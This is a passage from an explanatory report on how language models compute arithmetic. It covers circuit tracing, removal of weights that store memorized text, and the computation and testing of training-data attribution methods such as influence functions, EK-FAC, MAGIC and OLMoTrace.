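at least one of the totals on the right must also be above zero. The feature would then be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 as well, so it could not single out sums of 5. The network needs an intermediate step, and features for particular pairs of digits provide one.

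This table has an entry for 6 and 9 rather than for 36 and 59, so the model seems to recall the digit sum and calculate the rest. The same entry applies to every two-digit sum with those final digits, or 200 of the 10,000 ordered pairs. The rarity of 59 should hardly matter on this path once the model has recognized its last digit.

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text without written addition. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where a period of about 39 minutes had started at minute 6, so the next number was 45. It also helped to predict 1995 as the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Text like this could give a model practice at adding even though it contains no equation, so a search for plus signs may not fully separate practice with a number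 from ordinary mentions of it.

The substitute network does not reproduce the original perfectly, so the trace leaves out part of the calculation. The researchers found the same kinds of features across all 10,000 sums in a smaller model, but they did not compare common operands with rare ones.

### Removing weights that few texts use

Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a network that seemed to hold memorized text and measured which abilities suffered. Their method depends on the curvature of the loss, where the loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. A direction in the weights has high curvature if a small change along it makes the loss rise steeply, and it is flat if the loss hardly changes.

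The loss on a memorized passage rises steeply along the directions that store it. But different passages depend on different directions, so each of these directions looks nearly flat when averaged over many texts. A direction that most texts depend on keeps its high curvature in the average. Removing the flattest directions should therefore remove a lot of memorized text and spare shared abilities.

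The researchers estimated average curvature in OLMo 2 7B from about 20 million tokens. They then split weight matrices in the MLPs of three late layers into components, kept those with the highest curvature, up to 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. The edit reduced the share of memorized passages that the model recited exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%, and the share of famous quotations from 99.9% to 16.1%.

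The table compares this edit with a rival method that uses examples of memorized text to learn which individual weights to switch off. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Before | Curvature edit | Rival edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Counting listed objects | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
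| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Trivia with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 | 56.8 |
| Logical deduction, seven objects | 32.8 | 30.4 | 36.0 |

Arithmetic accuracy fell at least as much as recall of facts, while logical reasoning was mostly unharmed. The gains in logic were small. On the 250-problem Boolean test, accuracy rose by 4.8 points, a net gain of 12 correct answers. The loss in multi-step arithmetic was much larger, at 44 of 250 problems. In the paper's example of improved Boolean reasoning, the edited model reaches the right answer but makes a mistake in an earlier step.

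Merullo and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The arithmetic problems themselves may be memorized, at least in a model of this size, or solving them may require "narrowly used directions to do precise calculations". They do not choose between the two, and write that their results do not rule out that LLMs also contain "delicate structure" for arithmetic.

The parallel with facts supports the first explanation. Arithmetic and recall of facts both activate the flat directions more than ordinary text does. Among facts, the edit most damaged recall of relations that are probably rare in the training data. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries barely changed. But the researchers ranked the relations by a rough proxy for frequency, taken from a model with different training data, and they did not sort arithmetic problems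 by operand.

However, a general method for adding would also look flat if few texts used it, because the average covers all kinds of text. A direction that matters for every sum but for little else contributes almost as little to that average as one that stores a single passage. The edited layers also correspond to those where Llama 3 8B, another 32-layer model, produces its answers to arithmetic problems, so editing them could damage the calculation even if the model had stored no equations.

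One of the edited model's errors looks like damage of this kind. In a problem about sheep, it wrote the same steps as the original model and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. The rival edit cut recitation of the memorized passages to 6.0% but lowered the multi-step arithmetic score by only 2 points, so a model can lose many memorized passages and keep most of its arithmetic. However, the rival edit left 60% of the famous quotations intact, and this weakens the comparison because it removed a narrower range of memorized text.

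Narrow machinery seems the better explanation, mainly because circuit studies have found it in other models, but the edit alone cannot show which explanation is right. One could test the edited model on six-digit sums, which it is very unlikely to have stored. If its accuracy fell as much on those as on short sums, stored equations could not explain the drop.

### One circuit, several ways of writing numbers

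A model with machinery for addition should be able to use it for "forty-four plus twenty-two" as well as for 44 + 22. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested this in 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They used 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, each with two or three numbers of two or three digits, and wrote every problem in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words.

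For each model and format, they estimated how much each MLP unit contributed to the model's own answer, right or wrong. The numeric circuit was the 1% of units that contributed most on problems written in digits. The overlap score for two circuits is the number of units in both divided by the number in either.

| Format | Median accuracy (%) | Overlap with numeric circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4 | – |
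| English words | 36.4 | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9 | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8 | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 means the two circuits share about a quarter of their units, while two random sets of this size would share about 1%. Models with more overlap were more accurate in English (correlation 0.75) and Spanish (0.58). The correlation of 0.47 for Italian was not significant with only 13 models.

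The numeric circuit's contribution also helped predict which problems a model would get right. It was larger for correct answers in most models, with median correlations of 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian. Answers were almost always wrong when the circuit contributed little, and more likely to be right, though still often wrong, when it contributed a lot. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit's contribution added information beyond the model's own uncertainty, although uncertainty was clearly the better predictor in Spanish and Italian.

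The shared units suggest something more general than recall of stored equations, since equations stored in digits would not obviously help with a problem written in Italian. However, the models could find answers in different ways and use the same units only to output them. De Varda and colleagues say they cannot infer which computations the units perform.

### Circuits and rare operands

None of these studies relates the strength of a circuit to how often the operands occur in training text. Nikankin and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark, and Juan and colleagues all traced circuits on problems the model had answered correctly, which makes an effect of frequency harder to see. Few of GPT-J's correct multiplications involve rare numbers, which the frequency explanation is about. The model might calculate common products with one mechanism and guess rare ones with another, and the main experiments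 would detect only the first.

The method of de Varda and colleagues avoids this problem because it also works on wrong answers. Two of their 13 models are from the Olmo 3 family, whose training data is public, so researchers could count how often each number appears in that data, in digits and in words. They could then compare numbers of similar size and check whether the numeric circuit contributes less when the operands are rarer. A weaker contribution on rare numbers would suggest that the model has a procedure but does not apply it fully to them. If the contribution were equally strong but the answers were worse, the problem would more likely be in how the model represents the numbers or in a later step.

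## How data attribution scores are computed and checked

Data attribution tries to link a model's output, such as 414, to particular training documents. Tracing a circuit can show which neurons produce that output, but not which training text shaped them. One attribution method searches the corpus for text that matches the output. Another estimates how the output would differ if the model had trained without a given document. The surest way to check such an estimate is to change the data and retrain the model.

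### Searching the corpus

WIMBD ("What's In My Big Data?") and infini-gram are tools for counting and finding strings in very large corpora. Infini-gram uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there, so all occurrences of "23 × 18 =" are next to each other. A program can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens.

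OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, applied to trillions of training tokens, builds on infini-gram. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the main steps:

1. The program splits the model's output into tokens.
2. From the start of each word, it finds the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the corpus.
3. It adjusts the runs so that they do not break up words.
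4. It discards any run that lies inside a longer one.

OLMoTrace retrieves the matching documents and ranks them with BM25, a standard keyword search formula that gives more weight to rare words. It can miss a source when the wording changes slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did well on very short code snippets with renamed variables. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it did much worse than a rival method because each new name interrupted the match.

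A search for "23 × 18 = 414" finds every page with that exact string but misses other ways of writing the same fact, as do the filters that remove test problems. It also misses a worked solution to 27 × 18 that might have taught the model how to multiply.

A matching page may also have had no effect on the model. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) added copies of mathematics test problems to a small model's training data. A text encoder found the copies of 89.8% of the problems the model had memorized and 94.2% of those it had not. Finding a copy was therefore weak evidence that the model had learned from it.

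An influence estimate can assign a high score to the page about 27 × 18. But if the corpus contains a thousand copies of "23 × 18 = 414", each may score close to zero, because removing one leaves 999. The estimate may also miss the only copy of an equation, because researchers usually have enough compute to score only a sample of the corpus.

### From a reweighted loss to a formula

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, derive the estimate by asking what happens when one document counts slightly more in training. Suppose a model has parameters θ and trains on N documents, z₁ to z_N. Let L(z, θ) be the model's loss on document z. Training looks for the parameters θ* that minimize the average loss

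J(θ) = (1/N) × [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(z_N, θ)].

Now give one document, z_m, a small extra weight ε. The best parameters become

θ*(ε) = the θ that minimizes J(θ) + ε L(z_m, θ).

Setting ε to −1/N cancels the document's own share of J, which is the same as removing it. At a minimum, the slope is zero in every direction, so

∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε ∇L(z_m, θ*(ε)) = 0.

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each parameter. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

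H × dθ*/dε + ∇L(z_m, θ*) = 0,

and therefore

dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θ*).

H is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of J, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The Hessian records how the slope for each parameter changes as each parameter moves. The same push from a document moves the parameters less where the loss curves sharply than where it is nearly flat.

The last step goes from parameters to behaviour. Let f(θ) be the quantity of interest, such as the logarithm of the probability that the model writes 414 after "23 × 18 =". By the chain rule, the influence of z_m on f is

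I_f(z_m) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_m, θ*),

where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the product is a single number. Multiplying it by −1/N gives the predicted effect of removing the document. A document scores highly if training on it moves the parameters in a direction that makes 414 more probable.

The mean of 2, 4 and 9 is a small example. The mean, 5, is the value of θ that minimizes the average of the losses ½(θ − z)². Each loss has a second derivative of 1, so H is 1. At θ = 5, the slope of the loss on 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, so dθ*/dε is 4. Removing 9 means setting ε to −1/3, so the predicted change in the mean is 4 × (−1/3) = −1.33. The actual change is −2, because the mean of 2 and 4 is 3.

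The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of the full dataset. Removing 9 also removes a third of the curvature, and −1.33 divided by the remaining two thirds is −2. With a million numbers, the estimate for removing one would be only a millionth too small, but the estimate for removing a third of them would still be a third too small.

### Approximations for large models

The largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied has 52 billion parameters. Its Hessian would have 52 billion rows and 52 billion columns, making it far too large to store or invert. So they used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which makes several assumptions.

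EK-FAC treats the layers as independent, so the Hessian splits into one block per layer. Within a layer, it assumes that the inputs are independent of the gradients at the outputs. Each block then reduces to two smaller tables, one for inputs and one for outputs. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block would have a trillion entries, while the two tables have a million each. The "eigenvalue correction" uses actual gradients to re-estimate the curvature along each direction that these tables define.

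Grosse and colleagues also kept the attention weights and embeddings fixed and let only the MLP weights vary. Circuit studies suggest that MLPs do most of the calculation when a model adds numbers, so the scores should capture much of a text's influence on addition. But if training on a text that mentions 23 improves the model's embedding of 23, the scores leave out that improvement, so they could miss part of the effect that the frequency explanation predicts.

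Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and many different parameter settings may fit the data equally well. As a result, H may have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions. Grosse and colleagues therefore replaced H with G + λI. G is the Gauss–Newton Hessian, an approximation that never has negative curvature, and λI adds a small positive amount, λ, to the curvature in every direction.

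This makes the formula usable but changes what it estimates. The score now approximates the effect of giving one document slightly more weight, starting from the finished model and penalizing changes to its parameters and its other outputs. Retraining from scratch could have a different effect. Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss the formation of complex circuits and large reorganizations of what a model has learned. The change from memorizing to generalizing in modular addition may be one of these.

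Scores computed from the finished model also don't account for when it was trained on each document, a limitation that *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) discusses. A page from which the model learned single-digit products early in training could have a low score.

Even with EK-FAC, computing a gradient for every document would take as much compute as pretraining. The researchers tried scoring only the 10,000 sequences with the most keyword overlap with the query, but this can exclude relevant text that uses different words. They also scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens, for many queries at once.

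Influence was spread over many sequences. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. A score of 1 would mean that one more copy of a sequence would make the whole completion about 2.7 times as likely, but scores above 0.1 were rare. Scores were close to zero when the key phrases appeared in the reverse of their order in the query, so a page with "414 = 23 × 18" might get a low score for the query "23 × 18 =".

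### Checking scores by retraining

Grosse and colleagues compared their scores with the effect of adjusting a finished model, because retraining would have taken too much computation. EK-FAC did about as well as a much slower standard method. This supports their approximation of the curvature but does not show that the scores predict the results of retraining.

A direct check is to remove the top-ranked text, retrain, and compare the result with that of removing the same amount of text at random. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Bergson* after training a 7-billion-parameter model further on 130 million tokens, mostly about biosecurity. Removing the top 10% of tokens raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random tokens.

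Removal can also show that a ranking is too coarse. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make a small Pythia model less toxic. Removing the top-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Scoring individual tokens worked much better, because the document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text.

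These checks test only the top of a ranking. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests predictions for random sets of documents. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute it as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each leaving out the same share, such as 1%.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its loss on a test item.
3. Predict each loss from the attribution scores.
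4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses.

A score of 1 means the predictions put the retrained models in exactly the right order, and 0 means there is no relation. Because only the order counts, a method can get a perfect score even if all its predicted effects are ten times too small.

Their method, MAGIC, differentiates through the whole of training, from the last step back to the first, so it needs neither a minimum nor an inverse Hessian. They tested MAGIC by fine-tuning (further training) Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, on instructions and answers. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.97, while EK-FAC and the method from *TRAK* (2023), which compresses gradients by random projection, did no better than guessing. But MAGIC requires three to five times as much computation for each test item as training the model, which makes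 it impractical for pretraining.

### Doubts about reliability

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that three fast influence methods often failed on fine-tuned models. In one test, Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20 harmful examples and about 230 harmless ones. The model then gave harmful answers to 90.5% of test prompts, compared with 0.5% after training on harmless examples alone, so the harmful examples were clearly responsible. Yet the influence methods ranked a harmful example first in only 0.1% to 7.3% of cases. A simple comparison of the model's internal representations did so in 97.7%.

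They give three reasons for the failures: errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether training had converged, and the fact that a change in parameters need not change behaviour. They consider the third the most fundamental. MAGIC also uses a first-order estimate, but it calculates the derivative exactly and predicts the effect on loss very well. This suggests that the first two reasons matter more, at least when little of the fine-tuning data is removed.

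Random variation in training is another source of error. *f-INE* (2025) reports that three common methods gave inconsistent scores when the same training data came in a different order. If two models trained on the same corpus answer 414 and 462, no ranking of documents can explain the difference. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the problem by fixing the random choices, so they can ask what one particular model would have done with different data.

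Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, instead try to predict how the data affects the whole range of models that training could produce. They show that influence functions follow from this approach without the usual assumption that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped). This better justifies using influence functions on neural networks, but the approximations may still be poor.

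### Accuracy of current methods

Attribution is much less accurate for pretraining than one might expect from the MAGIC results for fine-tuning. Dagli and colleagues trained models with up to 1.38 billion parameters on up to 18.2 billion tokens. Their method, STRIDE, learns small adjustments to a model's activations that imitate the effect of training on a subset of the data. It then searches for a few documents that could account for those effects. STRIDE had the highest LDS at every model size, but never above 0.18.

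In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions find text that a model needed to learn a specific grammatical pattern or fact. They removed all the sentences they could find with that pattern or fact and trained a second model without them. They then took test items that only the first model got right and counted how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed set.

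The results for facts were poor. In the model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the top-ranked sentences contained both names in a fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% contained just one. Some of these may still have contributed to the model's answer. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points, so the model could often get the answer from other text.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3.5-4B invented facts so that they would know which documents had taught each one. As the number of documents stating the same fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of them that EK-FAC found fell from 70% to 45%, and the share that TRAK found fell from about 90% to below 10%. BM25 did well throughout because the invented names made the documents easy to find.

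One reason for the failures is that a model learns little from tokens it already predicts well. If p is the probability of the correct token, the gradient of the usual loss, −log p, is 1 − p times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. When p is 0.99, the usual gradient is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. The token 414 on a page with a familiar equation could therefore have almost no effect on the page's score. Switching to log-odds and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

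The table lists the main accuracy results, with the model and data used for each. LDS ranges from −1 to 1, and percentages are shares of documents or sentences.

| Study | Model behind the result | Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion parameters | Pretraining text, at least 10 million sequences scored | Not compared with retraining |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B | Fine-tuning data, 1% removed | LDS: MAGIC 0.97 |
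| Quirke and colleagues | GPT-2 | Fine-tuning data, 400 retrained models | LDS: MAGIC 0.98, SOURCE 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26, TrackStar 0.18 |
| Dagli and colleagues | 1.38 billion parameters | 18.2 billion tokens of pretraining text | LDS: STRIDE 0.17, keyword matching 0.09 |
| Sindlinger and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | 5.6 billion tokens of pretraining text, 5 million sentences scored | Best results in top ten: 30% to 86% for grammar, 26% to 35% for facts |
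| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | Fine-tuning data with invented facts, 50 documents per fact | Documents found: EK-FAC 45%, TRAK under 10% |

SOURCE divides training into a few segments and approximates each, while TrackStar compresses the gradients of the final model. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark covering data selection, toxicity filtering and factual attribution, found that no method was best on every task and that simple baselines were sometimes good enough. A low score for a page is therefore weak evidence that the page did not matter, especially in pretraining.

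### Probability is not accuracy

*Concept Influence* (2026) points out that an influence function needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the parameters. Accuracy changes in jumps, because an answer stays right until another becomes more probable. Researchers therefore usually measure the influence on the logarithm of the answer's probability.

A document with a smaller attribution score can affect accuracy when one with a larger score does not. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, 414, a probability of 0.60 and the next most likely answer, 462, a probability of 0.25. If removing a document lowers the log-probability of 414 by 0.1, its probability falls to 0.54 and the model still answers 414. On another problem, the correct answer might have a probability of 0.41 and the next most likely answer 0.40. Removing a document that lowered the correct answer's log-probability by only 0.03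 would then make the model answer incorrectly.

A document can also raise the probability of 414 without helping the model multiply. A page of unrelated sums might teach the model to write a bare number after an equals sign, which makes both 414 and 462 more probable. If the answer includes worked steps, most of its tokens may be ordinary words, and the score may mainly reflect the style of the explanation.

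Subtracting a document's influence on a wrong answer from its influence on the right one removes much of this effect. Sindlinger and colleagues did this with pairs of sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". For two of their four grammatical patterns, the score for the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the relevant text. For 23 × 18, one could compare the right answer, 414, with a wrong one, such as 462, but a different wrong answer might change how the documents rank.

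### Single documents and whole classes

Most attribution methods assume that the effect of removing a group of documents is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one. This fails even for the mean of 2, 4 and 9, which is 5. Removing 4 alone raises the mean by 0.5 and removing 9 alone lowers it by 2, for a total of −1.5, but removing both lowers it by 3.

When training examples repeat the same information, the sum of their individual effects can differ much more from the effect of removing them all together. Removing any one of the thousand copies of "23 × 18 = 414" would have an effect close to zero, and these effects would add up to very little, but removing every copy would make a model that relied on recall fail.

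Koh, Ang and colleagues found in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) that summing individual influence scores can be useful for ranking groups of training examples. They removed groups of similar examples making up 0.25% to 25% of the training data. Predicted and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, although the predictions were usually too small. But they used logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has a single minimum, and showed mathematically that such agreement is not guaranteed in general. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) derives a bound on the error that grows exponentially with group size, though errors in practice are much smaller.

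A method could have a high LDS and still fail to predict the effect of removing all of the thousand copies, because the test removes documents at random. Leaving out a random 1% of a corpus would remove only about ten of them. MAGIC's accuracy fell when Ilyas and Engstrom removed up to 20% of the data.

Matlin and colleagues distinguish between removing a document, giving it slightly more weight, and changing the mix of training data, and warn that an estimate for one does not apply to the others. The influence formula estimates the effect of a slight change in weight. Making the number 23 as common as 24 would change the mix, affecting millions of passages at once.

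## What data attribution has found about arithmetic

If a model answers 7 − 4 by recalling a line from its training data, pages containing "7 − 4 = 3" should affect its answer more than other pages do. If it applies a method, pages that work through similar problems with other numbers should also affect the answer. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to look for this difference in two Cohere models. They concluded that the models combine methods from many documents and do not simply retrieve answers. Ruis and colleagues wrote in a blog post that this surprised them because they had expected to find retrieval.

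### Two models and 5 million documents

The models, Command R 7B and Command R 35B, have 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and learned from the same text. Scoring all of it would have taken too much computation, so the researchers took six sequences from every training batch, for a total of 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, or 2.5 billion tokens.

Each model got 40 reasoning questions, 40 factual questions and 20 control questions. The reasoning questions covered two tasks per model, with 20 questions each.

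| Task | Model | Example | Numbers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step arithmetic | 7B | (7 − 4) × 7 | 0 to 20, positive answers |
| Slope of a line through two points | Both | (93, 28) and (74, 47) | 0 to 100 |
| Linear equation | 35B | 5x + 21 = 91 | 0 to 100, positive x |

The researchers limited the numbers so that the models got at least 80% of a larger set of 100 questions per task right when they wrote out their steps. For the factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, they chose 20 that the model answered correctly and 20 that it got wrong.

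A score estimates how much a document changes the log-probability of the model's whole response, including the intermediate steps. The researchers divided each score by the response's negative log-probability to compare long responses with short ones.

### Documents that affect many questions

A page that teaches a method should affect the answers to every question that needs it. The researchers therefore correlated the scores of all 5 million documents between each pair of questions. In the 7B model, pairs of slope questions had an average correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.06 for pairs of factual questions. Statistical significance means little here, because with 5 million documents even a correlation of 0.001 would be significant at the usual 5% level.

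The paper's appendix gives a better baseline, the highest correlation between any question of a given type and an unrelated question. The table shows how many same-type pairs exceeded it.

| Model and type of question | Pairs above the yardstick | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, two-step arithmetic | 84 of 190 | 0.96 |
| 7B, slopes | 120 of 190 | 0.88 |
| 35B, slopes | 138 of 190 | 0.96 |
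| 35B, linear equations | 34 of 190 | 0.95 |
| 7B, facts | 5 of 780 | 0.63 |
| 35B, facts | 0 of 780 | – |

The researchers attributed the correlations for linear equations mainly to superficial similarities. They also found no sign that documents about one type of problem helped with another, such as pages about linear equations helping with slopes.

The layout of the responses explains part of the correlation in the other tasks. Two slope responses from the 35B model that were identical except for their numbers had a correlation of 0.89. Two from the 7B model that both reached −22 but had different line breaks had a correlation of only 0.55. Line breaks should hardly matter if the scores reflected only the method.

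The control questions tested whether similar wording could account for the result. One states that a line has a slope of −22 and then asks for the slope. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.05 with those of the slope questions. But the response to this control question lacks both a calculation and the layout of a worked solution. A closer control would keep that layout and fill it with arbitrary numbers.

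### The search for answers

The researchers then looked for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents. They searched the top 100 by keyword and checked the matches by hand, then used Command R+, a larger Cohere model, to search all 500. For reasoning questions, they also counted an answer as present if its steps appeared in separate documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another.

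| Questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7B | 35B |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

The 7.4% rests on only two answers, both pieced together from separate documents. (Two of 40 would be 5%, so the percentage apparently has a smaller base.)

The low figures for reasoning would be uninformative if the sample did not contain the answers, so the researchers searched a random part of it. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found answers to steps in documents outside the top 500. For slopes and linear equations together, they found answers to only three steps. The evidence that models did not rely on available answers therefore comes mostly from two-step arithmetic, while the strongest correlations come from slopes.

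The contrast between facts and reasoning is smaller for single steps than for complete answers. Of the 43 documents the researchers found over both searches with the answer to a step in the 7B model's questions, 9 ranked in the top 0.02%, compared with 35 of 73 for factual answers. For the 35B model, the counts were 4 of 7 for steps and 15 of 17 for facts. All these shares are too high, because the researchers searched the top of the rankings more thoroughly than the rest. Still, a model that recalled each step separately would not need to have seen a complete answer.

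A cutoff at 500 also excludes some influential pages. For (5 + 4) × 2, a page listing sums such as 4 + 5 = 9 ranked 2,140th, still in the top 0.05%. For (5 − 3) × 12, the second most influential document was an exercise sheet on the order of operations that includes 5 − 3 = 2. That sheet was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so its worked steps probably mattered more than the equation 5 − 3 = 2 alone.

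### Pages that show a method

The best evidence for a learned method comes from the slope questions. Pages that showed how to find a slope, in code or in mathematics, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions with the 7B model and for all 20 with the 35B model. The researchers found 20 different such pages. One contains a JavaScript function that divides the difference in y by the difference in x. It uses variables instead of numbers, so a model could not have recalled an answer from it.

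The evidence is less clear for the other tasks. Command R+ labelled the relation between each question and its top 500 documents. For two-step arithmetic, it chose "similar operations on other numbers" 4,691 times and "similar operations on similar numbers" 2,246 times. This fits a general method, but without labels for a random set of mathematical pages, we can't tell whether the ratio is unusual. For linear equations, the most common label, used 13,434 times, was for pages that contained equations without solutions worked out. Such pages could make a model familiar with the notation, but they don't show how to find x.

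Code was also common among the influential documents. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied 50 to 62 times its usual share of the top 50 documents for reasoning questions. But much the same sources appeared at the bottom of the rankings, among the documents that most reduced the probability of a response. Code was also overrepresented for the control questions, which required no calculation. These counts therefore do not establish that code teaches models to calculate.

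### Recall that the method could miss

Ruis and colleagues consider whether the models depend on documents too rare to appear in the sample. For example, a sample of 2.5 billion tokens would be 0.25% of a corpus of one trillion tokens. If a solution appeared in 100 documents in that corpus, the sample would miss all of them 78% of the time.

They reply that the top documents were clearly relevant, that the sample contained many answers the models did not seem to rely on, and that the control questions mostly showed no correlation. They also think a model is unlikely to need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers.

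That last point is convincing, but a model could recall an equation as common as 7 − 4 = 3 even if no single copy gets a high score. The height of Everest is also on many pages, and it still appeared in the documents ranked 1, 4, 6 and 7, which supports the researchers' view. However, single-digit subtraction is probably far more common, and models predict the result with more confidence, which lowers the scores further.

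The same problem affects another of the study's findings. Individual documents usually had less influence on answers to reasoning questions than to factual ones, relative to the information in the response, and their influence varied less between questions. The researchers take this as a sign that the models generalize from a broad set of documents, but recalling an equation copied on thousands of pages would produce a similar pattern. For the 35B model, influence was also slightly more concentrated in the top documents for reasoning than for facts, the opposite of what one might expect if the model used a general method. The researchers suggest this may be because a model needs to see a fact many times to memorize it, but they say the difference in concentration could be noise.

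The study leaves out fine-tuning data, although the responses come from fine-tuned versions of the models. The researchers argue that fine-tuning mainly strengthens abilities a model already has. But fine-tuning data can also contain the closest match to a calculation. Using OLMoTrace, Liu and colleagues found that one step of an OLMo answer, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 items from 10, appears word for word in the model's post-training data. A search of pretraining text alone could have missed this match, though the match does not prove that the model copied the step.

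The influence scores also treat attention as fixed. This may matter little for single calculations, because in circuit studies of simple arithmetic, attention heads mostly copied the operands while MLPs produced the answer. However, Ruis and colleagues remark that the numbers in a response hardly seem to affect their correlations, and suggest that attention may determine those numbers. If so, the scores mainly help explain how the models learned to set out a solution, and help much less in explaining why the 7B model wrote 21 rather than 24.

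To check that high scores reflect real effects on accuracy, the researchers fine-tuned another 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading test that includes some addition, subtraction and counting. They then repeated the fine-tuning five times with 2,000 examples removed. Accuracy was 38% when they removed the most influential examples and 57% when they removed randomly chosen ones. They did not run a similar check for pretraining because it would have taken too much compute.

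### A shared method with uneven accuracy

Ruis and colleagues claim only that models can, in principle, reason by combining methods from related documents. They accept that a model may retrieve answers in other cases, and they do not say that reasoning is independent of how often things appear in pretraining data.

This is compatible with Razeghi and colleagues' finding that models were more accurate on common numbers than on rare ones. They tested two-digit multiplication without written steps, and GPT-J got most of the problems wrong. Ruis and colleagues chose problems that their models usually solved, and used no number above 20 for two-step arithmetic. Numbers that small are all common, so their study was unlikely to find a weakness on rare ones.

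Both results could hold for the same model. Suppose it solves 24 × 18 and 23 × 18 with the same steps, learned from the same pages, but recognizes 24, the more common number, correctly 98% of the time and 23 only 90% of the time. If it completes the remaining steps correctly 90% of the time, its accuracy is 88% for 24 × 18 and 81% for 23 × 18. The pages that taught the steps would influence both answers, and accuracy would still be higher for the problem with the more common number.

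In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), including Ruis, deliberately produced a similar pattern by fine-tuning GPT-4o on newly invented ciphers that shift letters along the alphabet. Accuracy was uneven across shifts when the training examples favoured certain ones. It depended less on the shift when the model was instead trained on the cipher's code, after training with other programs. Training on both the code and the uneven examples worked best.

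Qwen3-14B reached an average accuracy of 37% on invented arithmetic functions that it had seen only as code, but this required earlier training in working out the results of other functions. Without that training, it got few or none right. A page with a slope formula may likewise help a model only after the model has seen many formulas applied to numbers.

### Answer formats and fine-tuning data

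Later research gives more reason to suspect that attribution scores reflect the form of an answer. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from five benchmarks, including GSM8K, in seven answer formats, such as true or false, multiple choice and structured data. They then measured how closely the gradients of different examples aligned, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Examples from different benchmarks scored about 0.4 when they shared a format, while examples from the same benchmark scored about 0 when they used different kinds of format. The pattern held in eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

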